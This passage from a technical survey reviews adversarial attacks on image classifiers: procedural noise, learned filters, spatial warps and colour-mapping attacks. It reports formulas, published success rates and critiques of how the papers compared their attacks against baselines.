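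With 10,000 training images and ε = 10 levels, their patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks. The attacker needs white-box access, though, and has to learn a value for every pixel and colour. (Later attacks give a single pattern a wider reach. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) aims one at CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, and seeks success across datasets, models and tasks.)

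Universal perturbations often look like procedural noise, so Co and colleagues guessed that procedural noise might work as a universal perturbation without any training.

### Perlin and Gabor noise

To make Perlin noise, the attacker lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a pseudo-random direction. At every pixel, each of the four surrounding grid points contributes the dot product of its direction with the offset from that point to the pixel. A smooth blend of the four contributions gives a value $p(x,y)$ that varies gently across the image. The attack then adds up copies of this pattern at finer and finer scales and passes the sum through a sine:

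$$G(x,y) = \sin\Big(2\pi\phi \sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\Big(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x}, \frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\Big)\Big).$$

The four parameters are the grid cells' width $\lambda_x$ and height $\lambda_y$, the number of scales Ω (from 1 to 4), and φ, which controls how quickly the sine cycles. If the sum rises by 0.5 between two points and φ is 10, the sine goes through five full cycles, producing five pairs of light and dark bands. The sine is used mainly to create these bands, though it also keeps the output between −1 and 1, as a tanh would.

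Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch at random points:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)} \cos\Big[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega)\Big].$$

σ controls how fast the patch fades from its centre, λ is the spacing of the stripes, and ω is their direction. A fourth parameter, ξ, is the number of evenly spaced directions the attacker combines, from 1 to 12. A final step evens out the contrast.

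Both functions are strongly non-linear in their parameters. For example, doubling φ moves nearly every band rather than doubling the perturbation. Ω and ξ are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot compute a gradient with respect to them.

### What random settings achieve

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings for each kind of noise and applied every pattern to the same 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 levels. Their baseline was random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by the full 16 levels. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered images and about 27% of those with random noise. The median Perlin pattern raised the error to 57.7% and the strongest to 73.2%. For Gabor noise, the median was 49.1% and the maximum 61.8%. The random noise already uses the full budget, so the structure of the patterns must account for the difference.

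The median Perlin pattern must have fooled Inception v3 on at least 46% of the images it had classified correctly, and the strongest pattern on at least 65%.

The next table gives error rates in per cent for five models. The second column of rates is for one strong Perlin pattern applied to every image. The last three columns count an image as an error if any of the patterns tried fools the model, as if the attacker could try many times. The random noise column is based on 10,000 tries and the other two on 1,000 each.

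| Model | Unaltered | One Perlin pattern | Any random noise | Any Gabor | Any Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 86.7 | 57.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 77.4 | 55.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3 | 73.2 | 46.8 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |

Adversarial training removed only about a third of the extra errors caused by the single Perlin pattern, and about a tenth of those caused by 1,000 tries. The training had used gradient-based attacks, whose perturbations look quite different from Perlin noise. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, likewise found that defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

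Settings that worked well on one model usually worked well on the others. Between any two models, the correlation of error rates across settings was 0.80 or higher. An attacker could therefore pick a setting that works well on their own model and expect it to be among the better ones elsewhere. The correlation isn't a transfer rate, however, and weak settings may account for part of it. Gabor patterns fell into a strong group and a weak group, so their correlation may mainly reflect which patterns do very little on any model. The adversarially trained model differed somewhat from the rest on Perlin noise, resisting narrow bands better than wide ones.

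### How much the search adds

The search method is Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems with few parameters. The attacker tries some settings, then fits a statistical model that predicts the result of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. They then try the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, update the model and repeat.

To find a universal Perlin pattern for Inception v3, Co and colleagues ran this search on 50 to 500 images and tested the result on the 5,000 others. The patterns gave error rates of 70.2% to 72.9%. The best of the 1,000 random settings had reached 73.2%, and the top 2% had all exceeded 70.2%. The search used up to 100 trials. With 100 random draws, an attacker would have an 87% chance of including at least one setting from that top 2%, but would still have to identify it using a small set of images. Optimisation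 therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points compared with a typical random setting, but probably by very little compared with the best of 100 random settings.

The results are similar when the attacker chooses a separate pattern for each image. With Perlin noise and up to 1,000 queries per image, the search succeeded on 92.8% of the images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, compared with 91.6% for random settings. With Gabor noise, random settings did better, succeeding on 86.1% of images compared with 83.6% for the search.

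With Perlin noise, the search needed an average of 8.4 queries per success, compared with 36.3 for random settings. But the random baseline didn't use results from earlier images. An attacker who always tried the strongest random pattern first would succeed on at least 65% of these images with a single query, so a better baseline could have removed much of this difference.

Having so few parameters also limits the attack. Raising the query limit from 100 to 1,000 increased the Perlin search's success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, so for most of the remaining images, probably no Perlin setting fools the model. Another attack, which estimates gradients over the whole image, reached a success rate of 96.9% but used 888 queries per success.

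A follow-up with Gabor noise helps explain why random settings do so well. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) counted changed predictions at ε = 12, using a narrower range of settings. On Inception v3, the middle half of the patterns changed between 32.8% and 36.9% of predictions, against about 13% for random noise. Results varied far more between images than between patterns. A quarter of the images kept their label under at least 99.7% of the patterns, while another quarter changed label under at least 65.6%. An optimiser gains little by choosing among patterns when success depends mostly on the image.

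### Simplex and Worley noise

In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021) used Simplex and Worley noise with fixed settings and no search. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise on a triangular grid, and Worley noise shades each pixel by its distance from randomly scattered points. At ε of about 12 levels, Worley noise with 100 points gave error rates of 63.4% on Inception v3, 62.1% on VGG-19 and 41.8% on a network designed by automated search.

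Yan and colleagues used weak baselines to conclude that their noise beats both transferred gradient attacks and universal perturbations. PGD examples built on Inception v3 gave VGG-19 an error rate of 29.2%, which is about its ordinary error rate in the test by Co and colleagues. The original universal perturbation gave VGG-19 an error rate of 39.9%, but it was built for a different network, Inception v1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had changed 77.8% of VGG-19's labels at nearly the same ε with a pattern built for that network. Procedural noise is therefore a good option for an attacker with no access to the model, but it doesn't match a universal perturbation built with access.

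Researchers still use Perlin noise as a test attack, for example against object detectors in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025).

### A learned filter of 27 weights

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, replaced noise with a convolution filter, the operation that image editors use to blur or sharpen. The filter $k$ slides over the image $x$ and computes a weighted sum of each pixel's neighbourhood, which the attacker adds to the image:

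$$x' = x + x * k.$$

A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights per colour channel, or 27 in all. The attacker learns these weights by maximising a source model's loss over a set of training images, minus a penalty on the squared weights that limits the size of the change. This requires white-box access to the source model. The attacker can then apply the filter to any new image in a single pass, without gradients or queries.

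Training took 25 epochs on 100 to 3,000 images. Earlier attacks that also alter an image in one pass use neural networks with 3.4 million to 234 million weights, at least 100,000 times as many parameters as this attack.

Warnecke and Rieck set the size of the change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower for larger changes. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change in levels,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}(255/r).$$

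A PSNR of 30 means a typical change of about 8 levels, and a PSNR of 20 means 25.5. FGSM at ε = 16 has a PSNR of about 24, so the main tests allowed larger changes at 20 than most pixel attacks make. Warnecke and Rieck judge the changes imperceptible at 30 but find visible spots of blurring at 20.

At a PSNR of 20, a filter learned from only 100 images fooled VGG-13 56% of the time. A standard edge-detection filter fooled it 27% of the time, and did no better than random noise of the same size on two of the three networks. Learning therefore mattered much more for filters than for procedural noise. The overall success of 3-by-3 filters is less clear because the paper's abstract gives a range of 30% to 80% across networks and its introduction gives 45% to 94%.

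The learned filters resemble a checkerboard. In one ResNet-50 filter, the centre and corner weights are negative and the other four are positive, so its response to a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard is about 60 times its response to a flat area. It therefore amplifies the finest detail in the image, whereas HAAM adds only smooth changes. With a larger filter at a PSNR of 30, 39% of ResNet-50's new labels were "window screen". The strongest Gabor pattern of Co and colleagues also often produced that label, so the networks may be responding to something like a fine mesh.

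The filters transfer well in relative terms. The table shows each filter's success as a percentage of what the target's own filter achieves.

| Filter learned on | VGG-13, PSNR 20 | ResNet-50, PSNR 20 | Inception v3, PSNR 20 | VGG-13, PSNR 30 | ResNet-50, PSNR 30 | Inception v3, PSNR 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 100 | 102 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| ResNet-50 | 93 | 100 | 82 | 50 | 100 | 51 |
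| Inception v3 | 86 | 69 | 100 | 91 | 75 | 100 |

A filter can exceed 100% because the PSNR values were only approximately equal. A high percentage can also correspond to a low absolute success rate, particularly on Inception v3, the hardest of the three networks to fool. All three are convolutional networks about a decade old, so the results may not apply to vision transformers.

### Few parameters without non-linearity

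Procedural noise has few parameters and is non-linear. The filter attack also has few parameters, but its perturbation is linear in both the image and the weights. For a given image, the columns of $J$ are 27 shifted copies of its colour channels, whatever the weights. Adding more filters side by side would not change this, because their sum is another filter. An attack with few parameters that transfers between networks therefore doesn't need a non-linear function. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) offers similar evidence, reporting that black-box attacks become more efficient when the attacker confines the search to a low-dimensional subspace.

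The filter probably degrades image quality more because it has so few parameters. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which have a free value for every pixel, changed 84.5% of VGG-19's labels under an L2 budget equivalent to about 5 levels per value. The filter needed changes five times as large to reach its 56% on VGG-13, even though its perturbation adapts to each image.

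A non-linear function can produce more varied perturbations than a linear one with the same number of parameters. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) used a single wave as a universal perturbation and varied only its horizontal and vertical frequencies. These are whole numbers, and on a 224-by-224 image they give about 25,000 different waves, whereas a linear function with two parameters could only mix two fixed patterns. At ε = 10 levels, one wave changed between 34.6% and 49.7% of predictions on four ImageNet networks. Random noise changed at most 11.5%, and universal perturbations optimised pixel by pixel changed 45.5% to 64.8%.

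Tsuzuku and Sato derived this non-linear attack from a linear theory of the networks. They proved that a stack of convolutional layers with no activation functions responds most strongly to single waves, and expected real networks to behave similarly. Variety helps most when effective patterns are rare, but many Perlin patterns are effective, which is why random settings worked almost as well as optimised ones.

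## Spatial warps: moving pixels instead of changing them

Warnecke and Rieck's learned filter mixes each pixel with its neighbours using the same weights everywhere. Warping an image also mixes neighbouring pixels, but with weights chosen separately at each point, so that parts of the image shift slightly. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, stAdv. It fools undefended models on nearly every image. It also had early success against adversarially trained models, but later results have been weaker, and warps alone seem to transfer to other models less well than ordinary pixel attacks.

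### Flow fields and bilinear sampling

A flow field gives every pixel of the altered image a displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$. To fill in the pixel at $(u_i, v_i)$, the attacker reads the original image at $(u, v) = (u_i + \Delta u_i,\, v_i + \Delta v_i)$. This point usually lies between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear sampling, a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x_q\,\big(1-|u-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v-v_q|\big).$$

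The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the result always lies within the range of the four original values. The attacker therefore doesn't need clipping or a tanh to keep the image valid.

A warp has two displacement values per pixel, or 178,802 for a 299 by 299 pixel image, compared with 268,203 colour values. It therefore has many parameters, unlike procedural noise. What a warp can produce is limited mainly by the image itself.

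Suppose a grey pixel has the value 100, its right-hand neighbour has the value 200, and the displacement is 0.3 of a pixel to the right. The new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. This change of 30 levels is nearly twice the common budget of 16, although the edge has moved by only 0.3 of a pixel. If both pixels had been 100, the value would not have changed. Between a black pixel and a white one, a displacement of only 0.063 of a pixel is enough to change the value by 16 levels.

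The derivative of the new value with respect to the displacement is the difference between the neighbours, here 100 levels per pixel. These differences are the entries of the Jacobian $J$. For a grey image, $J J^\top$ is diagonal, and each pixel's weight is its squared local contrast. With equal pixel gradients, a plain gradient step on the flow field therefore changes a pixel with a contrast of 100 levels a hundred times as much as one with a contrast of 10. This fits the flow fields that Xiao and colleagues plotted, where the largest displacements lay along the edges of objects.

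Displacements of a fraction of a pixel also blur the image. Sampling halfway between two pixels averages their values, which would turn a fine checkerboard into uniform grey. Some of the attack's effect may come from lost detail rather than movement.

### The smoothness penalty and the search

Left alone, the search could move neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions and tear the image apart. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimise

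$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Carlini–Wagner logit margin with κ = 0, $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$, and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. Two neighbours displaced by 0.3 and 0.1 in the same direction add 0.2 to the sum each time it counts the pair. Shifting the whole image by any distance adds nothing, so the penalty limits bending and not displacement. It probably helps the search as well. The loss gives a pixel in a flat region no reason to move, but the penalty pulls it along with neighbours nearer an edge.

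The optimiser is L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. A line search then shortens each step until the objective falls enough. This is expensive, and the penalty doesn't give the attack a budget that others can reproduce. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, instead allowed no displacement longer than 0.3 of a pixel on 32-by-32 images and used a version of PGD. At each step they scale every pixel's flow gradient to the same length, keeping its direction:

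$$(a, b) \mapsto \frac{(a, b)}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}.$$

On a grey image this is approximately PGD's sign step, with each pixel's step multiplied by its local contrast. Twenty steps cut an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, also build a deformation from repeated gradient steps.)

### Success and realism

Xiao and colleagues report white-box success of 99.95% to 100% on three MNIST models, and of 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 models. For ImageNet they show only individual examples, but later papers report success rates. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) fooled a ResNet-50 with stAdv on every image in a sample from ten classes. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) fooled Inception v3 on 98.8%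 of 903 ImageNet-style images.

To test realism, Xiao and colleagues showed people an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, 93 people chose the warped image 47.0% of the time (±2 points). If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%, so people did slightly better than chance. Pixel attacks did at least as well in a similar test by Bhattad and colleagues with three-second exposures, where people chose the altered image 47.0% of the time for stAdv, 49.7% for Carlini–Wagner and 50.6% for BIM.

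Aydin and colleagues removed the time limit and asked 77 participants whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants called the stAdv image the same only 50.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% when the two images were identical. The study used only ten originals, but the gap is large. Apparently a warped image looks natural at a glance, but people can often spot the change when they have time and can compare it with the original.

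Aydin and colleagues' own attack warps only the colour information, not the brightness, because people notice brightness distortions more easily. Participants called these images the same 77.5% of the time. The attack uses no smoothness penalty and fooled a CIFAR-10 model on 98.1% of images, about as often as stAdv. A milder version passes the displacements through a tanh to keep them below one pixel, which lowered the success rate to 88.8%.

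### Models trained against pixel changes

Xiao and colleagues expected warps to fool models hardened by adversarial training, because those models had never seen warps. On MNIST, stAdv fooled hardened models on 28% to 50% of images, while neither FGSM nor Carlini–Wagner exceeded 9%. The table gives Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 success rates in per cent, followed by those that Aydin and colleagues found for hardened ResNet-50s. Ensemble training uses adversarial examples built on several other models.

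| Test | Model | Trained on | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-32 | FGSM | 13.1 | 11.9 | 43.4 |
| | | Ensemble | 10.0 | 10.3 | 36.9 |
| | | PGD | 22.8 | 21.4 | 49.2 |
| | Wide ResNet-34 | FGSM | 5.0 | 7.6 | 31.7 |
| | | Ensemble | 4.7 | 8.4 | 29.6 |
| | | PGD | 14.9 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| Aydin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | FGSM | 57 | 66 | 30 |
| | | Ensemble | 92 | 91 | 74 |
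| | | PGD | 32 | 68 | 27 |

The order reverses in the later test, where stAdv does worse than both pixel attacks in every row. One likely reason is that the two teams measured different things. Xiao and colleagues seem to have built their examples on the undefended models and then tried them on the hardened ones. Zhang and Wang's PGD-trained wide ResNet misclassified 14.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.1% after a direct FGSM attack. The 14.9% and 13.9% for the PGD-trained wide ResNet in the table look much more like ordinary errors than the results of a direct attack. If so, the 2018 figures measure transfer, and stAdv's real effect on that model was about 17 points.

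Aydin and colleagues attacked the hardened models directly, with ε = 8/255. If they also held stAdv to this limit, they restricted it severely, because moving an edge with a contrast of 100 levels by just 0.08 pixels would reach the limit. Their result therefore doesn't show that warps are weak without such a limit. However, Bhattad and colleagues also found no advantage for stAdv when they tested examples made on ResNet-50 against a hardened ResNet-152, which all three attacks fooled about 1.4% of the time.

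Zhang and Wang's experiment gives a clearer comparison because each attack has a stated budget and targets the hardened model directly. Their PGD-trained model kept 45.6% accuracy under warps of up to 0.3 of a pixel, and 44.9% under PGD with ε = 8. Training on pixel changes therefore protected the model considerably against small warps. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy to 11.6%, so the warp still causes errors that pixel changes within that budget do not. Training on warps alone gave 70.8% accuracy against warps but only 18.7% against PGD.

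Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found the same connection on three datasets. As they used more PGD steps in training, models became steadily more robust to flow-field warps but tended to become less robust to rotating and shifting the whole image. They attribute the difference to scale, since flow fields mostly disturb small regions where colours change sharply.

Larger warps are harder to defend against. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed displacements of up to three pixels on CIFAR-10, ten times Zhang and Wang's limit, and then smoothed the flow field. An undefended model's accuracy fell to zero, and a model trained on such warps reached only 14.3% accuracy. DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean the input before classification, kept 79.1% accuracy against additive perturbations but 23.1% against warps. Nan and colleagues'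 defence searches for a clean image and a flow field that together reproduce the input. Its accuracy was 48.2% when the attack was known to be a warp, and 25.4% when it had to allow for other kinds of attack.

A black-box attacker can also learn a warp. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) searches over a normal distribution of flow fields, much as NATTACK does over pixels, and warps only the fine detail left after subtracting a blurred copy of the image. With up to 10,000 queries, it fooled four hardened ImageNet models on 95% to 98% of images, compared with 71% to 86% for the best rival attack on each model. Most of the rivals had to stay within ε = 0.05 but the warp did not, so its lead is partly due to unequal limits.

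### One warp for many images

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, learned a single flow field to use on every image. Their attack, GUAP, combines it with a universal additive perturbation $d$:

$$x' = W_f\, x + d.$$

Here $W_f$ is the matrix of bilinear weights for the flow field $f$. For a fixed $f$, the warp is linear in the image, like a filter whose weights vary from place to place. The same flow field therefore produces a different perturbation on each image, strongest where that image has edges.

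A small network takes random noise and outputs both $f$ and $d$. The attacker scales each to its budget, applies them to a batch of training images, and adjusts the network to raise the classifier's loss. The training objective uses the logarithm of each image's loss so a few badly misclassified images don't dominate the average.

The budget for $d$ is the usual ε. The warp's budget, τ, limits the root-mean-square difference in displacement between neighbouring pixels. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a limit on every pair of neighbours, but a single pair can exceed τ while the root mean square stays within it. Shifting the whole image uses none of this budget, just as it adds nothing to stAdv's penalty.

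They trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 50,000 others. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation, ε = 0.04 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| GUAP without the warp, ε = 0.04 | 97.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 90.6 |
| GUAP with the warp, ε = 0.03 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GUAP with the warp, ε = 0.04 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

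Most of the gain over the original universal perturbation, 11 to 19 points, came from the new way of learning the additive part. At equal ε, the warp added another 1 to 7 points. That understates its effect when few images are left to fool. On GoogLeNet, the warp cut the share of images that survived the attack from 9.4% to 2.2%. It also more than made up for reducing ε from 0.04 to 0.03, and the combined change was smaller in L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the warp added 5.3 points on VGG-19 but only about one point on each of two other networks.

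The warp helps most when training images are scarce. With 1,000 images, the combination at ε = 0.03 fooled GoogLeNet about 80% of the time. The additive part alone reached that rate only with 4,000 images.

Zhang and colleagues also credit the warp with improving transfer, but they report no transfer results without it. For the combination at ε = 0.03, success between different networks ranged from 32% to 94%, with a mean of about 70%. It is unclear which networks make the best sources. The table's caption implies that perturbations built on the VGG networks transfer well to all the other networks and that those built on GoogLeNet transfer poorly to VGG. According to the text, however, GoogLeNet's perturbations fool every other network more than 82% of the time, which would be true only if the table's rows and columns were swapped.

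### Transfer of warps alone

Bhattad and colleagues tested stAdv without any additive perturbation. Its examples built on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 5.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for BIM and 16.5% for Carlini–Wagner. On VGG-19 the rates were 8.9%, 13.0% and 11.0%. All three attacks had fooled the source model on nearly every image, so the order would be the same under either way of counting transfer. stAdv did better than the other two on an undefended ResNet-152, but its rate was only 4.1%, against 1.1% for each of them. These results look poor for stAdv because BIM without momentum is already a weak baseline for transfer.

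In a smaller test, Zhang and Wang attacked a model trained on warps and pixel changes together, which had 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks generated on an undefended model lowered its accuracy to 90.4% with warps and 90.7% with PGD. Attacks generated on another model trained in the same way as the target lowered it to 85.2% with warps and 82.4% with PGD.

Liu and colleagues report much higher transfer for their query-based warps, reaching 73% on ImageNet and 83% on CIFAR-100 for the best pair of models on each dataset. They compare the warps only with other query attacks, the closest of which reached 26% on ImageNet and 84% on CIFAR-100. Without results for I-FGSM or a momentum attack on the same models, we can't tell from these figures whether warps transfer better than gradient-based pixel changes.

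Attackers can also use random warps while building an additive perturbation, by averaging gradients over distorted copies of the image. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares several such distortions. Elastic warps, which are smoothed random flow fields, reached less than 70% success at their best strength, more than ten points below perspective changes. Warps controlled by a 3-by-3 grid of points stayed below 75%. The paper's explanation is that bending straight lines and distorting shapes makes the gradients unreliable. The final images in this attack contain no warp, so these results don't show how well warping works as an attack in itself.

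stAdv's weak transfer may also be partly due to setting κ to 0, which hurts the transfer of the Carlini–Wagner attack too. Raising κ in stAdv would show how much of the weakness comes from the warp itself.

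## Colour functions: one learned mapping for every pixel

A warp moves pixels around the image. ReColorAdv leaves every pixel in place and moves its colour through colour space instead. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, learn a single function $f$ and apply it to every pixel:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\to\; (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

Laidlaw and Feizi's functional threat model is the set of images an attacker can produce by applying a single colour function to every pixel. In the additive threat model behind FGSM and PGD, each pixel gets its own change. Because a colour function maps pixels of the same colour to the same new colour, most edges and shading survive. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore expected people to tolerate larger changes, much as they might not notice a slight brightening of a whole photograph.

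ReColorAdv was most useful in combination with other attacks. Later colour attacks often transfer better than PGD, but the evidence that their images look natural comes mostly from automatic quality scores, which don't always match human judgements.

### A grid of learned colours

The attacker places a regular grid of points $g_j$ in three-dimensional colour space and learns an output colour $\theta_j$ for each. A colour $c$ between grid points gets a weighted average of the outputs at the eight corners of the box around it, which is trilinear interpolation:

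$$f(c) = \sum_{j} w_j(c)\,\theta_j, \qquad w_j(c) = \prod_{k=1}^{3}\Big(1 - \frac{|c_k - g_{jk}|}{h_k}\Big).$$

The sum runs over the eight corners, and $h_k$ is the grid spacing along axis $k$. In a grey image only one axis matters. Suppose it has grid points at levels 100 and 110, with learned outputs of 106 and 112. Level 103 is 30% of the way between them, so every pixel at 103 changes to 0.7 × 106 + 0.3 × 112 = 107.8.

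The weights depend only on the original colours, so for a given image the new colours are linear in $\theta$, apart from any conversion between colour spaces. The mapping $f$ can be a very non-linear function of colour, but the attacker searches over a linear family, as with Warnecke and Rieck's filter. The entry of $J J^\top$ for two pixels is the sum of $w_j(x_a)\,w_j(x_b)$ over the grid points, which is zero unless the grid cells containing their colours share a corner. A gradient step therefore changes each pixel's colour according to the combined gradients of all pixels of similar colour, wherever they are in the image.

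The main version's grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points and 49,152 parameters, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values. If each pixel's colour fell in a separate part of the grid, $f$ could change every pixel's colour independently, and only the smoothness penalty would discourage this. On such small images, using a single function may restrict the attack much less than it seems to.

### The bound, the smoothness penalty and CIELUV

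Each grid point may move by at most $\varepsilon_k$ along axis $k$. Interpolation averages the displacements of the surrounding grid points, so the colours between them stay within the same bound. In RGB the bound is 0.1, or about 25 levels, three times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8.

The bound alone would let the attacker lighten one shade of green and darken the next. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore add stAdv's smoothness penalty, with the same λ of 0.05, but apply it to the displacements of neighbouring grid points in colour space instead of neighbouring pixels. They also considered limiting how steep $f$ could be, but this would allow a function that turns every pixel the same colour. The rest of the objective is the Carlini–Wagner margin with κ = 0, and they minimise the whole objective with Adam over 300 steps.

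Distances in RGB match perceived colour differences poorly. In the CIELUV colour space, pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different. It has one axis for brightness (L) and two for hue and colourfulness (U and V). RGB attacks left bright green patches that the CIELUV version avoided. A coarser grid along L also helped, because with a fine one the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

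The attack was also stronger in CIELUV than in RGB. With 100 steps, an undefended model kept 8.2% accuracy under the RGB version, 4.4% under the CIELUV version and 2.1% under a version using an approximation of HSV (hue, saturation and value). Part of CIELUV's lead over RGB might come from an unequal bound. Laidlaw and Feizi say that their CIELUV bound of 0.06 allows changes of 6 in L and 3 in U and V. But their formula for rescaling U and V divides by 200, so 0.06 would allow a change of 12 in U and V.

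### Darkening plus a small additive change

Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining a functional attack with an additive attack can produce images that neither can produce alone. In one case, the additive attack may change each pixel of a grey image by up to $\varepsilon_1$, and the functional attack multiplies the whole image by one number between $1-\varepsilon_2$ and $1+\varepsilon_2$, with $\varepsilon_2 > \varepsilon_1 > 0$. The result holds if the image has at least two pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and at least one pixel is brighter than $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2$.

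For example, let the image be (0.5, 0.8), with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.03$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$. Darkening by 10% gives (0.45, 0.72), and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives (0.48, 0.72). The additive attack cannot reach this image because the second pixel has changed by 0.08. The functional attack cannot reach it either, because the first pixel is now 96% of its old value and the second is 90%.

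The theorem shows that the combination can produce extra images, but not that those images fool a classifier. An additive attack with a budget of 0.11 could also reach every image that the combination can produce here. The combination is useful only if people notice uniform darkening less than separate changes of the same size to individual pixels.

There is some evidence that combining ReColorAdv with pixel changes makes an attack less visible. Laidlaw and Feizi measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance that is computed from a neural network's features and correlates with human judgements. At a given error rate, the combination had the lowest LPIPS.

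### ReColorAdv alone and in combination

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The pixel attack has a budget of 8/255, and the warp is stAdv. The first three models are ResNet-32s. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for pixel changes.

| Model | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixel | Pixel and ReColorAdv | Pixel and warp | All three |
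|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on pixel changes | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Trained on all three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

On its own, ReColorAdv cuts the undefended model's accuracy to 3.0%, but the ordinary pixel attack cuts it to zero. ReColorAdv is weaker than the pixel attack against every model in the table, despite its larger bound.

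Adding ReColorAdv to the pixel attack lowers the TRADES model's accuracy from 53.6% to 22.0%. The paper's best-known results, accuracies of 3.6% and 5.7%, come from combining all three attacks. Most of that drop in accuracy does not need ReColorAdv, since pixel changes and warps together already lower accuracy to 3.7% and 8.6%.

The 3.6% also reflects poor training. The model trained on all three attacks kept only 7.3% accuracy against pixel changes, compared with 30.6% for the model trained on pixel changes alone. These defences all date from 2019, so the figures don't measure how well current ones work.

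Converting images to greyscale did not stop ReColorAdv, which can change brightness as well as hue. The accuracy of a model trained on grey images still fell to 4.1% under the attack. Laidlaw and Feizi did not test whether adversarial examples built on one model fool another.

### Learned tone curves

Photo editors let users adjust colours by bending a curve that maps each input level to an output level. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this into an attack called ACE, and then revised it as AdvCF in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020). The curve has $K$ straight pieces of equal width. For a value $x$ in the $k$-th piece, AdvCF's output is

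$$F(x) = \frac{1}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}\Big(\sum_{i<k} \theta_i + (Kx - k + 1)\,\theta_k\Big).$$

Each parameter sets how much the curve rises over its piece. With four pieces and θ = (1, 4, 3, 2), a value of 0.375 lies halfway along the second piece and becomes (1 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.3. If all the parameters are equal, the image doesn't change. The curve never falls, so the brighter of two values in a channel never becomes the darker one. The standard setting is 64 pieces, which requires far fewer parameters than ReColorAdv's grid.

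ACE penalises parameters that stray from their starting values. AdvCF instead clips each one to between $1/K$ and $\varepsilon/K$, with ε = 16 in the main comparison. This ε limits the curve's shape and is not measured in pixel levels. At this setting, some pieces of the curve can be 16 times as steep as others, which is enough to move a value from 0.2 to 0.8, or about 150 pixel levels.

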